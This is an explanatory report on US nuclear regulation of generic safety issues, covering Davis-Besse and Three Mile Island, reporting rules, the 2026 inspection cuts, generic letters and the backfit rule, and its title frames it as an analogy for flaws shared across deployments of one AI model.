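# Generic safety issues and generic letters in US nuclear regulation, and what they suggest for flaws shared by deployments of one AI model

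## What is a generic safety issue?

In October 1972, someone wrote anonymously to a committee of reactor experts in Washington about Kewaunee and Prairie Island, two nuclear plants under construction in the Midwest. The writer warned that if a steam pipe broke outside the containment building, the escaping steam could disable equipment that operators need to shut the reactor down safely. Within seven weeks, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, had asked every utility with a reactor operating or under review for an operating licence to check for the same weakness, as the senior regulator Edson Case recounted in *Proposed Reply to Messrs. Nader and Abbotts* (1978).

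In US nuclear regulation, a generic safety issue is a safety concern about design, construction or operation that may affect all nuclear plants, several of them, or one class of plant. The definition comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix G*, an official history of the programme that deals with such concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors in 1975.

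The most serious generic issues are called unresolved safety issues. An unresolved safety issue affects a number of plants, raises important questions about whether existing safety requirements are adequate, and has no final resolution yet. It also involves conditions that are unlikely to be acceptable over the plants' whole lifetime, which implies that they are acceptable for now.

The programme's founding document, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Program for the Resolution of Generic Issues* (1978), explains that an issue enters the programme only after the staff have decided that plants can safely keep running while it is studied. The regulator handles more urgent problems separately. In 1975, for example, it found wear in the channel boxes (the metal sleeves around the fuel bundles) of boiling-water reactors and cut the power at which those reactors could run. If the staff's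 first judgement was right each time, none of the open generic issues is an emergency, however many there are.

Under the rules in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, an issue counted as "resolved" once the agency had either set new requirements or guidance, or recorded a decision that none were necessary. Any repairs at the plants came afterwards. The NRC's outside advisers used the word even more loosely. In 1977 they conceded that they had closed some items only "in an administrative sense", with the technical work unfinished. One example was the failure of a reactor to shut down when a fault requires it. The advisers had listed this item as resolved based on a 1973 staff report, but the NRC still listed it as a top-priority task four years later.

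The programme's entry criteria are narrower today. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists seven tests. Among them, an issue must apply to at least two facilities and must not already be covered by another NRC programme. It must be possible to resolve the issue through new or revised regulation, policy or guidance, and the staff must be able to assess its risk in reasonable time. The issue must also be well defined, discrete and technical, which presumably excludes a broad concern such as poor management at many plants, however serious.

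### The parts of a plant

In March 2026 the United States had 94 operating power reactors at 54 plants, with an average age of about 44 years, according to the Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry*. The NRC's oversight programme covers 95 because it includes Palisades in Michigan, which its former owner closed in 2022 and Holtec is bringing back, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* reported on 30 November 2026 that the reactor had fuel in its core but had not restarted, so 94 is the better figure for reactors that make electricity.

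The core of the Palisades reactor, used here as an example, holds 204 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of long thin metal tubes full of uranium pellets, and 45 control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction. The core sits in the reactor vessel, a thick steel container. The vessel's lid, called the head, is removed for refuelling and then bolted tightly back on. In a reactor of this type, the control rods hang from drives above the head, and their shafts pass through the head inside metal nozzles.

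Palisades is a pressurized-water reactor (PWR). *Operating U.S. commercial power reactors*, a page from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists 94 running reactors, of which 63 are PWRs and 31 are boiling-water reactors (BWRs). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic Safety Considerations* (2011) explains how the two types make steam. Pumps in a PWR drive water through the core at such high pressure that it heats up without boiling. The hot water then flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators, which are tall heat exchangers. Its heat passes through the tube walls to a second circuit of water, which boils and drives the turbine. If a tube leaks, radioactive water from the core can enter the second circuit and escape the containment. A BWR has no steam generators. Its water boils in the reactor vessel, and the steam goes straight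 to the turbine.

After the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with several per cent of the reactor's full power, and fuel without water will overheat and eventually melt. Much of a plant's safety equipment therefore exists for the loss-of-coolant accident, a break or leak that drains cooling water from the reactor faster than normal systems can replace it. Emergency core cooling pumps then force new water into the reactor vessel. The containment, a strong sealed structure of steel or concrete around the vessel and its main pipes, should hold in whatever escapes.

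The emergency pumps of a PWR first draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment where the spilled water has collected, and recirculate that water. BWRs have a large pool inside the containment that condenses escaping steam and supplies emergency pumps. In both types, a screen or strainer has to keep debris out of the pumps without blocking the flow of water.

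### Layers of defence and measures of risk

American regulators do not rely on any single piece of this equipment. Their doctrine, defence in depth, is based on the premise that "men will err and materials will fail", in the words of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1978 plan. Designers should first build a plant conservatively enough to run without the failures that start accidents. They should then add back-up systems that take over automatically when essential equipment fails, and further back-ups to protect the public if a very unlikely accident still happens.

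Layers of safety equipment help only if they fail separately. Suppose one emergency pump fails on one demand in a hundred. Two pumps with nothing in common will fail together about once in ten thousand demands. If both have the same badly made bearing, or both draw on the same clogged sump, the second pump adds much less protection than that figure suggests. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a shared fault like this disables both pumps. A generic safety issue also involves one cause, but it affects many plants across the country. It doesn't always lead to common-cause failures, because a fault can exist at fifty plants without ever disabling two pumps at once.

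The NRC often compares faults by core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor-year of an accident that damages the fuel. A fault that raises this figure by one in 100,000 seems minor at a single plant, but if all 94 reactors have it, the country's yearly chance of core damage rises by nearly one in a thousand.

Core damage frequency doesn't measure how much radiation reaches people. For that the NRC uses the person-rem, a unit of collective dose. The rem measures the dose to one person, and the person-rem adds up the doses to everyone exposed, so a thousand people who each receive a tenth of a rem receive 100 person-rem in total. In the figures the NRC used to rank issues, the mildest release from a PWR, in which the core did not melt, gave people within 50 miles a collective dose of 120 person-rem, and the worst gave them 5.4 million. The estimates don't account for evacuation.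 NRC staff used them, along with repair costs, to decide which shared problems deserved attention first.

### Why different plants have the same faults

Generic safety issues would matter less if every plant were a one-off, but a plant can be unique as a whole and still consist largely of things that other plants have too. The Congressional Research Service says most plants were custom-designed and custom-built, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 digest of industry data says each reactor is considered unique. The American Nuclear Society's *Project 81* calls it a myth that every plant is a one-off, because many began as an engineering firm's standard drawings, which the firm then altered for the customer, the site and the make of reactor.

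General Electric supplied all the boiling-water reactors, and Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox supplied the pressurized-water ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists 31 boiling-water reactors, 19 of which have the same model of containment, General Electric's Mark I. The firms that designed the rest of the plant, known as architect-engineers, worked with reactors from different vendors. Bechtel, for example, worked on plants with reactors from all four vendors, so a flaw in one firm's pipework or wiring design could appear in plants with any make of reactor.

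Plants from different vendors can also share a material. All three PWR vendors made steam generator tubes from the same nickel alloy, Alloy 600, and when tubes began to deteriorate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened three parallel tasks, one for each vendor. Sometimes plants share a component supplier. The NRC's *Task Action Plan Items*, a catalogue of the early issues, has an entry for the reliability of safety relief valves from one manufacturer, Target Rock.

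Flaws in shared analysis are harder to see than flaws in shared hardware. The anonymous letter of 1972 was about what a pipe rupture would do to nearby equipment, a question that designers of other plants also had to go back and answer. Ultrasonic inspection of the pipes would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, if many plants rely on the same calculation method and it is wrong, they can all pass their safety analysis and share the error.

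### Who does what

Up to five commissioners, appointed by the president, lead the NRC. They set policy and vote on the larger decisions. The staff do the technical work, write the requirements and inspect the plants. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which received the 1972 letter, is a separate panel of experts that reviews applications for reactor licences and advises the commissioners. It can urge the staff to address an issue but cannot order a plant to do anything.

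The licensee, the company that holds a reactor's operating licence, is responsible for the reactor's safety. When the NRC wants something from many licensees, it writes to all of them. Some of these documents are plain notices, and others request a formal answer. As a last resort, the NRC issues binding orders. Licensees seldom work out their answers alone. Those with similar reactors form owners' groups, which split the cost of tests, analyses and repair methods, often with the vendor that designed the reactors. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, studies problems such as corrosion and develops ways to inspect for them. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It sends teams to judge how well plants are run and passes operating experience from one company to another.

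### How the programme began

The regulator had lists of shared problems well before it had a programme for them. The advisory committee published its first status report on generic items in December 1972 and its sixth in November 1977. In late 1976 the NRC published a discussion of 27 technical issues raised by members of its staff who thought the agency was handling them badly.

On 8 October 1976, while working on the budget, the commissioners told the staff to write a plan for resolving generic issues, with schedules, priorities and manpower. A task force began work in February 1977. The four divisions of the reactor office then proposed more than 130 tasks for the top category and more than 225 for the next. A steering committee merged duplicates and removed pure policy questions, and by July it had 133 tasks: 41 in Category A, 72 in B, 17 in C, and 3 in D, the category for work not worth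 the money. Each Category A task had a named manager and a written plan, and any delay to its schedule needed the consent of the committee's chairman. That the NRC had to introduce such ordinary management practices suggests it had run this work loosely before.

In December 1977, Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that had created the NRC. The section required a plan for the "specification and analysis of unresolved safety issues" by 1 January 1978, action to implement corrective measures, and annual progress reports. Legislators also wanted timetables, cost estimates and the reasons for each priority. The staff had about three weeks to submit the plan, and they met the deadline because most of the plan already existed.

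Section 210 does not define an unresolved safety issue. The House version of the bill said "generic safety issues", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used the two phrases as synonyms in the plan it sent to Congress. The staff later distinguished them, and from January 1979 published reports identifying the issues serious enough to be called unresolved safety issues. The NRC's catalogue of 142 early items lists about two dozen as former unresolved safety issues, including steam generator tubes, cracked pipes in boiling-water reactors and the performance of containment sumps.

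The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and John Abbotts, of the Public Interest Research Group, objected to the plan within months. In June 1978 they asked the NRC not to license any new plant until it had resolved every significant generic issue that applied to that plant. They estimated that at the planned pace, resolving the top two categories would take until 1985. Their better argument was that if a study ends by showing that a change is necessary, the NRC must either exempt the plants it has licensed in the meantime from the change, and accept some loss of safety, or make their owners rebuild.

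Case, then acting director of the reactor office, drafted a refusal. He wrote that only about 40 of the 130 tasks in the top three categories concerned whether safety requirements needed raising, and that not all of those applied to any one plant. Others dealt with environmental questions or better guidance for applicants, and some might lead to looser rules. This is a fair answer to the count, but it leaves the argument about timing largely unanswered, and the steam-pipe issue somewhat supports Nader and Abbotts there. Owners of plants that were already running or nearly finished had to add barriers and pipe restraints, or move equipment and piping. Some needed so long that the staff required extra inspections of the pipes in the meantime.

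## How does the NRC learn that a fault at one plant is shared by others?

On the evening of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, was running at about 9 per cent power because it was new and still working up to full output. A false signal interrupted the water supply to a steam generator, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should, but then failed to close. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded a fall in pressure from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

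The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the rest of the system under pressure. Operators used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole system held, but the level is misleading when the leak is at the top of the tank. As pressure drops, water elsewhere in the system boils, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the level rises while the reactor is losing coolant. The operators saw the rise and cut back the emergency pumps, because they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a second valve in the same line. The fuel was not damaged because the reactor had been at such low power.

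Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the event, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that it started almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. The two reactors were nearly identical, as Devanney points out in *A Little Background*, but the one at Three Mile Island was close to full power, and its operators took more than two hours to close the second valve. By then much of the core was on its way to melting.

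### Eighteen months of warnings

The NRC heard about the 1977 event quickly. Toledo Edison, the plant's owner, told the regional office in Chicago, according to the NRC's *Loss of Reactor Coolant Pressure*, and filed a written report on 7 October. Babcock & Wilcox, the vendor of both reactors, helped with a fuller account, *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977), which it sent to the utility on 1 November.

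On the same day Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, suggested to colleagues that the company tell all its customers when operators could safely cut back the emergency pumps. J. F. Walters, who worked in customer service, disagreed. He argued that the operators had done what their training required, and that leaving the pumps on might fill the whole system with water and strain it. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's emergency cooling analysis, took Kelly's side in a stronger memorandum. Dunn warned that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the fuel and damaged it. In August the service department asked a third department whether a completely full system was safe. Babcock & Wilcox had sent its customers no new instructions by the time of the accident.

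Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached a similar conclusion without studying Davis-Besse. The authority was building two Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and Michelson had worked out on paper how a very small leak would unfold. He found that the pressurizer level was a poor guide to the amount of water in the reactor. The authority sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. An early draft also reached an NRC reviewer through a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and the reviewer drafted a note about the misleading level. The note went to staff reviewing applications for new plants, but nobody sent it to the plants already running.

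James Creswell, an NRC inspector in the Chicago office, had also been pressing for a closer look at Davis-Besse. He eventually bypassed his managers and met two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

So the vendor and the regulator both had the essential facts, but neither had anyone whose job was to work out which other plants could have the same event and who could get the answer to the operators.

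### How one event points to others

The official record of the 1977 event made that question easy to miss. The NRC's *Categorization of Accident Sequence Precursors* lists the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. That is a wiring error at one plant, and someone who read only that entry would have had no reason to look elsewhere. But the valve could stick for other reasons at other plants, the misleading level followed from the layout of the cooling system, and operators elsewhere had learned the same rule about a full pressurizer.

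Engineers who look for shared faults have to separate what failed from why it mattered. If a part failed, they look for plants with the same model or production batch. If metal cracked, the alloy, stress, temperature and water chemistry may matter more than the manufacturer, so they look first at plants where these conditions are similar. If a calculation was wrong, they ask who else used the same method or left out the same case. If people did the wrong thing for reasons that seemed right to them, the engineers compare written procedures and training across plants. At Davis-Besse in 1977, only the last two approaches would have found the danger.

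Hardware faults are the easiest case. On 9 October 1980 the NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse, who works at the plant full time, learned that tests had found a bad leak in a check valve, which is meant to let water flow only one way. A month later every licensee could read about it in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-41* (1980). Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*, found that the overwhelming majority of such notices and letters dealt with defective or badly handled components, and very few with human performance. This gap is awkward because the most serious lesson of the 1970s was about what operators believed.

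### Duties to report

Three federal rules require companies to tell the NRC about faults. The table gives their main terms as of 2025. The NRC has since begun to rewrite much of its rulebook.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72, telephone notice | Licensee | A declared emergency, an unplanned reactor trip, a seriously degraded plant or the loss of a safety function | One, four or eight hours, depending on the event |
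| 10 CFR 50.73, licensee event report | Licensee | Most of the same events, breaches of the plant's operating limits, and single causes that disable separate sets of back-up equipment | 60 days from discovery |
| 10 CFR Part 21, defect report | Licensees and suppliers of safety equipment or services | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate, then two days to notify the NRC and 30 to report in writing |

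The telephone notice is fast but often wrong or incomplete about the cause. The licensee event report is better for finding shared faults because it must give the manufacturer and model of any component that failed. It must also mention earlier similar events, but only those at the same plant, so the reader has to make the comparison with other plants. Both reports are required only when something goes wrong or someone notices a fault, so a mistaken calculation can sit in a file for decades without being reported.

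Part 21 should catch some of those cases, since it covers suppliers, who know where else they have sold the same part or analysis. Its weakness is that the supplier first decides whether the defect is serious enough to report. The NRC investigated one supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, in late 1979. According to the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, an employee with a concern filled in a form, a manager co-signed it, and the licensing group sent copies to twelve units. The technical evaluation had no time limit. Before Three Mile Island, employees filed about 20 forms a year, and about one in five led to a report.

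In the case under investigation, the engineers who noticed the problems did not file a form at the time. In November 1978 Toledo Edison asked whether Davis-Besse could lower the minimum water level in its steam generators from 10 feet to 3. An engineer who looked for the supporting analysis found that it assumed 32 feet, and that nobody had formally analysed 10. Colleagues then noticed that their company had also not analysed a small leak with the main coolant pumps still running. In December Lucius Cartin, a senior engineer, advised the company to keep both gaps from the NRC and from Toledo Edison. As a licensee, Toledo Edison had stricter reporting duties, so telling it would have amounted to telling the NRC.

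The engineers told the investigators that they had seen both gaps as technicalities, not hazards. They feared the NRC might overreact by demanding analyses at short notice or shutting plants down. Dunn had reassured several of them. They may well have been sincere, but the second gap turned out to matter, and by the time of the investigation the company had a form on file about it. When the company did the analysis, it found that part of the fuel would be uncovered and cooled by fast-moving steam. This cooling requires the pumps to keep running. In July 1979 the NRC told operators of pressurized-water reactors to stop the pumps early in such an accident, because fuel could overheat if the pumps stopped partway through. Raymond Lukin, service manager for Davis-Besse, said that after Three Mile Island he would certainly have filed a form on the same facts.

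### People who read the reports

In 1979 the NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, which did not license plants and could spend its time looking for patterns in event reports. Michelson became its director (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Subcommittee on Babcock & Wilcox Reactor Plants*, 1988). The office's studies fed into the generic issues programme, and the NRC kept a table matching them to issues. The office could recommend action but not require it, and it relied heavily on what licensees chose to write down. The NRC abolished it in 1999 and divided its work among other offices. After severe corrosion was found on the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002, the agency again set up a central group to screen operating experience.

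In precursor studies, NRC researchers take a real event or a period of broken equipment and estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. These estimates can reveal that an event was serious even though the report of it looked routine. The method works less well for faults that the risk models leave out, and the results often arrive long after the event.

Some relevant events happen at foreign plants. In 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss plant with Westinghouse reactors, and the pressurizer level rose misleadingly there too. American rules did not require Westinghouse to report it. Regulators now exchange event reports through an international system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, but participation is voluntary and countries choose which events to submit.

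Nuclear companies share information with each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They may be more candid with the institute than with the NRC because it keeps its reports confidential, but this also means that outsiders can seldom check whether a warning went out or who acted on it. Members of the public can petition the NRC to act against a licensee under 10 CFR 2.206, but they have to rely mostly on published documents to make their case.

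### Fewer inspections from 2026

Inspectors can find a fault before it causes an event, whereas the reporting rules mostly reveal faults only afterwards. The NRC is now reducing inspections. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, proposed cutting routine inspection by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. Congress had asked for more efficient oversight in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 President Trump told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens.

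King also cited the safety record, in which precursor events had fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000 and unplanned reactor trips had roughly halved. These are real improvements, but relying on the precursor count from now on is risky. The count includes broken equipment that caused no event, and inspectors find some of that equipment, so fewer inspections could lower the count without making any plant safer. King acknowledged that without large teams and deep reviews of plant design, inspectors might miss some latent faults and be slower to notice early signs of decline.

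The commissioners approved the plan in March 2026 with changes that Herrera (2026) sets out in *Staff Requirements*. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC (2026) announcement that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect high levels of safety performance.

The cut to engineering inspections, in which visiting specialists check designs, calculations and modifications, matters most for finding shared faults. These inspections took an average of 280 hours a year. King wanted 175 hours every year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, which Obadina and Siwy put at about 58 hours a year in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. Two commissioners had argued for keeping the yearly visit. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, wrote that these inspections produce mostly minor findings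 because they look for equipment that is close to failing, so the severity of the findings is a poor measure of the inspections' value. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, wanted no further cut until the NRC had reviewed how the yearly version worked. Crowell also cited a finding from Three Mile Island that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones it had already licensed. Herrera's memorandum describes the agency's "resource focus" as shifting "from oversight to licensing".

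King had also wanted to drop the separate team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. Over ten years, inspectors had made 12 findings in this area above the lowest grade of significance, and none came from the team inspection. Marzano replied that ending it alongside the other changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. The commissioners kept the team but made it smaller, sent it every three years instead of two, and limited it to the plant's corrective action programme. Resident inspectors can now choose whether to examine a plant's use of other plants' experience, which is the most direct check on whether a warning from one plant has reached another.

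The NRC has also raised the threshold for publishing a finding. In general, a fault must now have had an actual effect, such as a reactor trip or a safety system out of service. If a loss of safety margin leaves equipment working, inspectors will treat it as minor. A design error still counts if it means engineers can no longer presume the equipment would work. Plants must correct minor faults too, but Crowell noted that some will now appear only in the licensee's own records. An analyst comparing published reports from 54 plants would then have fewer small faults to match. The NRC (2026) began writing the new threshold into its inspection manual in May.

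### Faster answers to dissent

The official who signed King's paper for Region III, the Chicago-based office that oversees Davis-Besse, refused to concur, and a staff member filed a formal objection to the new threshold. The NRC has not published the objection. NRC staff can contest a draft decision through a non-concurrence or a settled one through a differing professional opinion.

The NRC is making its reviews of non-concurrences and differing opinions much shorter. Non-concurrences used to take 59 working days on average, and the target for a differing opinion was 135, plus up to 92 for an appeal. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets as 11 to 15 working days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing opinions. Staff will first rate each issue's safety significance, and those assigned to a case will work on nothing else until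 they finish. King told the magazine that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the agency shouldn't spend years on them.

The NRC has also abolished appeals. According to the NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), staff had submitted 63 differing opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal changed the outcome. That is a reasonable case against appeals, and quicker answers should help both dissenters and managers. The early rating of significance is harder to defend, because the NRC closes an issue rated low without further action, and the dissenter and the managers often disagree about how significant the issue is. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers, for example, would have rated their unanalysed pumps as low.

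In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which received the anonymous letter of 1972. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on safety-significant matters, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee can still review emerging safety issues, which could include a new shared fault.

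Two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, had already requested every non-concurrence and differing opinion from the agency's experts on the reforms, along with the managers' replies and the advisory committee's letters. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published their request, dated 18 September.

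## What can the NRC ask or order every plant to do?

Most of what the NRC sends to nuclear plant owners is advice or a request. It calls these documents generic communications because each goes to a whole class of licensees. The four types are information notices, regulatory issue summaries, generic letters and bulletins. None of them can impose a new requirement, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005). To make a licensed plant do something new, the NRC has to issue an order or write a rule.

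A generic letter can compel an answer if the NRC invokes the regulation 10 CFR 50.54(f). The licensee must then reply in writing and under oath, and the NRC can use the reply to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes replying a condition of every power reactor's operating licence, so a company that ignored the letter would breach its licence. If the company answered but declined to make the repair the NRC had suggested, it would not be in breach, and the NRC would have to accept the refusal or find a stronger instrument.

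### From notice to rule

The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest. "The committee" is the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, an internal NRC panel.

| Instrument | Purpose | Urgency | Must licensees reply? | Must they act? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Share recent operating experience | Days to weeks | No | No | No committee review or public comment |
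| Regulatory issue summary | Explain a staff position, endorse industry guidance or invite volunteers | Low | No | No | The committee may review it |
| Generic letter | Request information, analysis or repairs on a technical issue | Routine, usually months | Yes, if it invokes 50.54(f) | No | Public comment and the committee; the backfit rule if it requests action |
| Bulletin | Request information or action on a serious and urgent issue | Days to weeks | Yes | No | No public comment; the committee, if necessary after issue; the backfit rule if it requests action |
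| 50.54(f) demand | Get facts that bear on whether a licence should stand | Set case by case | Yes | Only the work needed to answer | The issue's safety significance must justify the burden, unless the NRC is checking compliance |
| Order | Modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or stop a practice | Can take effect at once | If the order says so | Yes | The backfit rule or one of its exceptions |
| Rule | Bind a whole class of plants, including future ones | Usually years | If the rule says so | Yes | Public comment, the committee and the backfit rule |

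The NRC expects licensees to check whether an information notice applies to their plants and to consider acting on it. They don't have to report what they find, so the notice warns them of a fault but doesn't show how many plants have it.

Regulatory issue summaries are mostly about policy and paperwork, but they can matter for shared faults. The staff may use one to clarify how they read an existing regulation, and that clarification can amount to a stricter requirement. The index in the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists them for every year from 1999 to 2026.

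The main difference between a bulletin and a generic letter is speed. According to the NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, the agency seeks public comment and talks to the industry before issuing a generic letter, but it can send a bulletin without doing either. The same source says generic letters seldom invoke 50.54(f) unless the NRC has failed to get the information another way. The NRC's later web page, *Generic Communications Program*, says generic letters typically require responses.

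NRC managers told the Inspector General's office that a generic communication generally takes at least several months, but the agency can move much faster. In March 2002 it issued an information notice five days after a cavity was discovered in the Davis-Besse vessel head, and a bulletin six days after that. The NRC also regulates the medical use of radioactive material. A cancer patient died on 21 November 1992, at least partly from a radiation overdose. On 7 December the NRC received a second report of a radioactive source coming loose from treatment equipment, and it issued a bulletin the next day. Presumably the second case persuaded the staff that the fault was not confined to one clinic.

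Even urgent requests for information must comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. A federal agency that asks ten or more companies for information must show a control number from the White House budget office, and without one the companies do not have to answer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC's security office sent advisories without the number. The Inspector General believed this gave licensees grounds to ignore the requests in them.

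The NRC issues orders when it cannot rely on agreement. It used them in 2003 to require inspections of reactor vessel heads and in 2012 to require new equipment after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already licensed. The current rule, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, covers changes to a plant's equipment and design, and to the procedures and organisation needed to run it. A new regulation can cause a backfit, and so can a new staff interpretation of an old one, because otherwise the staff could tighten a requirement simply by reading it more strictly.

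The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* describes backfits as an inherent part of regulation and sorts them into three types, each with its own justification.

The first type is a change that a plant needs for adequate protection of public health and safety, the minimum required by the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC must always impose such a change, without having to show that the benefit is worth the cost. The same applies when the agency redefines what level of protection is adequate.

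A compliance backfit makes a plant comply with its licence, the NRC's rules and orders, or the licensee's own written commitments. It is also exempt from the cost test. For both exceptions, the NRC must document its objectives, reasons and grounds for using the exception, though in an emergency it can act first and document them later. The licensee can ordinarily choose how to meet the required standard. If the NRC has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost when choosing among those that meet the standard.

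For every other backfit, the NRC must find that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. A change that adds almost no protection therefore fails even if it is cheap. The rule doesn't attach a number to "substantial".

The backfit rule lists nine factors for the analysis. Besides the change in public risk, the staff consider the cost of installation and of keeping the plant shut during the work. They also consider the radiation dose to plant workers, since repairs inside the containment can expose them. The staff must ask whether extra equipment would make the plant more complicated and so less safe, and whether differences in type, design or age make the change less useful at some plants. A fault shared by thirty plants may therefore not lead to the same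 repair at all of them.

Nader and Abbotts warned in 1978 about licensing plants while generic issues were still open, and the rule partly supports their warning. The NRC can require an improvement without a backfit analysis if it settles the issue before it licenses a plant. After licensing, the same improvement has to pass the cost test unless it is needed for adequate protection or compliance, and the expense of altering a finished plant counts against it.

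### Two lawsuits over cost

The NRC's predecessor wrote the first backfit rule in 1970. It allowed the regulator to require changes that gave "substantial, additional protection", and did not mention cost. By the end of the 1970s, critics said that the NRC was asking both too little and too much of plants under the rule. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that separate groups of NRC staff raised concerns that utilities felt they had to satisfy to get their plants approved, and that the agency did no detailed analysis of benefits and costs. Some of the resulting changes had not made the plants safer. Both complaints can be true, because an agency with no consistent method can easily ask too much of one plant and too little of another.

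In 1985 the NRC added the cost test. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had long criticised the agency, sued. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred the NRC from considering cost in any backfit decision. It also objected that the NRC's analysis left out the money saved by preventing an accident, and that the public had no chance to comment at any stage, although licensees could appeal at each one.

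Writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva rejected the broad argument but still struck down the rule. He read the Act as having two tiers. Under one section, the NRC must ensure adequate protection, and it may not consider cost in deciding what that means or in enforcing it. Another section allows the NRC to demand more than this minimum but doesn't oblige it to, so there it may weigh costs as strictly as it likes. On this reading, some risk can remain even when protection is adequate, and most improvements to a reasonably safe plant would fall in the second tier.

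The 1985 rule failed because the NRC meant to consider cost in deciding whether to raise the minimum standard. The agency told the court that it would do so, but that licensees would have to meet the existing minimum whatever the cost. Mikva held that the Act ruled out considering cost either in setting the minimum or in enforcing it. He called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and said he suspected the NRC had made it vague on purpose. Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the NRC could consider cost above the minimum, but declined to join the long discussion of the minimum because the two sides did not dispute its scope.

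In a corrected rule issued in June 1988, the NRC promised never to consider cost when defining, redefining or enforcing adequate protection. The Union sued again, arguing that the NRC needed objective criteria to separate changes necessary for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule as written in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989) and left the group free to challenge particular uses of it.

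The Union lost, but its objection was good. Owners must fit a new valve, whatever it costs, if the NRC decides that plants need it for adequate protection, but they may never have to fit it if the NRC decides that it improves on adequate protection. The rule contains no measure for telling the two cases apart. A fixed numerical line would also cause problems, because the staff would have to apply it to faults that risk models handle badly, such as the misleading water level at Davis-Besse in 1977.

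### The Committee to Review Generic Requirements

People other than the staff who want a change also judge whether it meets the backfit rule. In late 1981 the NRC began having senior managers review proposed requirements before they went to plants, and the Committee to Review Generic Requirements still does this. It advises the executive director for operations, who is responsible for backfit analyses.

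The committee looks for backfits that the staff have not recognised or have not justified. One might be a bulletin that requests action, or a summary that presents something new as a "clarification". The committee also watches for what the NRC calls forward fitting, in which the agency approves a licensee's request only if the licensee accepts a new requirement it did not ask for. The congressional auditors had criticised a similar practice.

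*Annual Report on the Review Activities* (King, 2026) describes three levels of review. The committee handles routine matters by email. For complex matters, the staff make a formal presentation. At the third level, the committee also holds a public meeting if outsiders request one.

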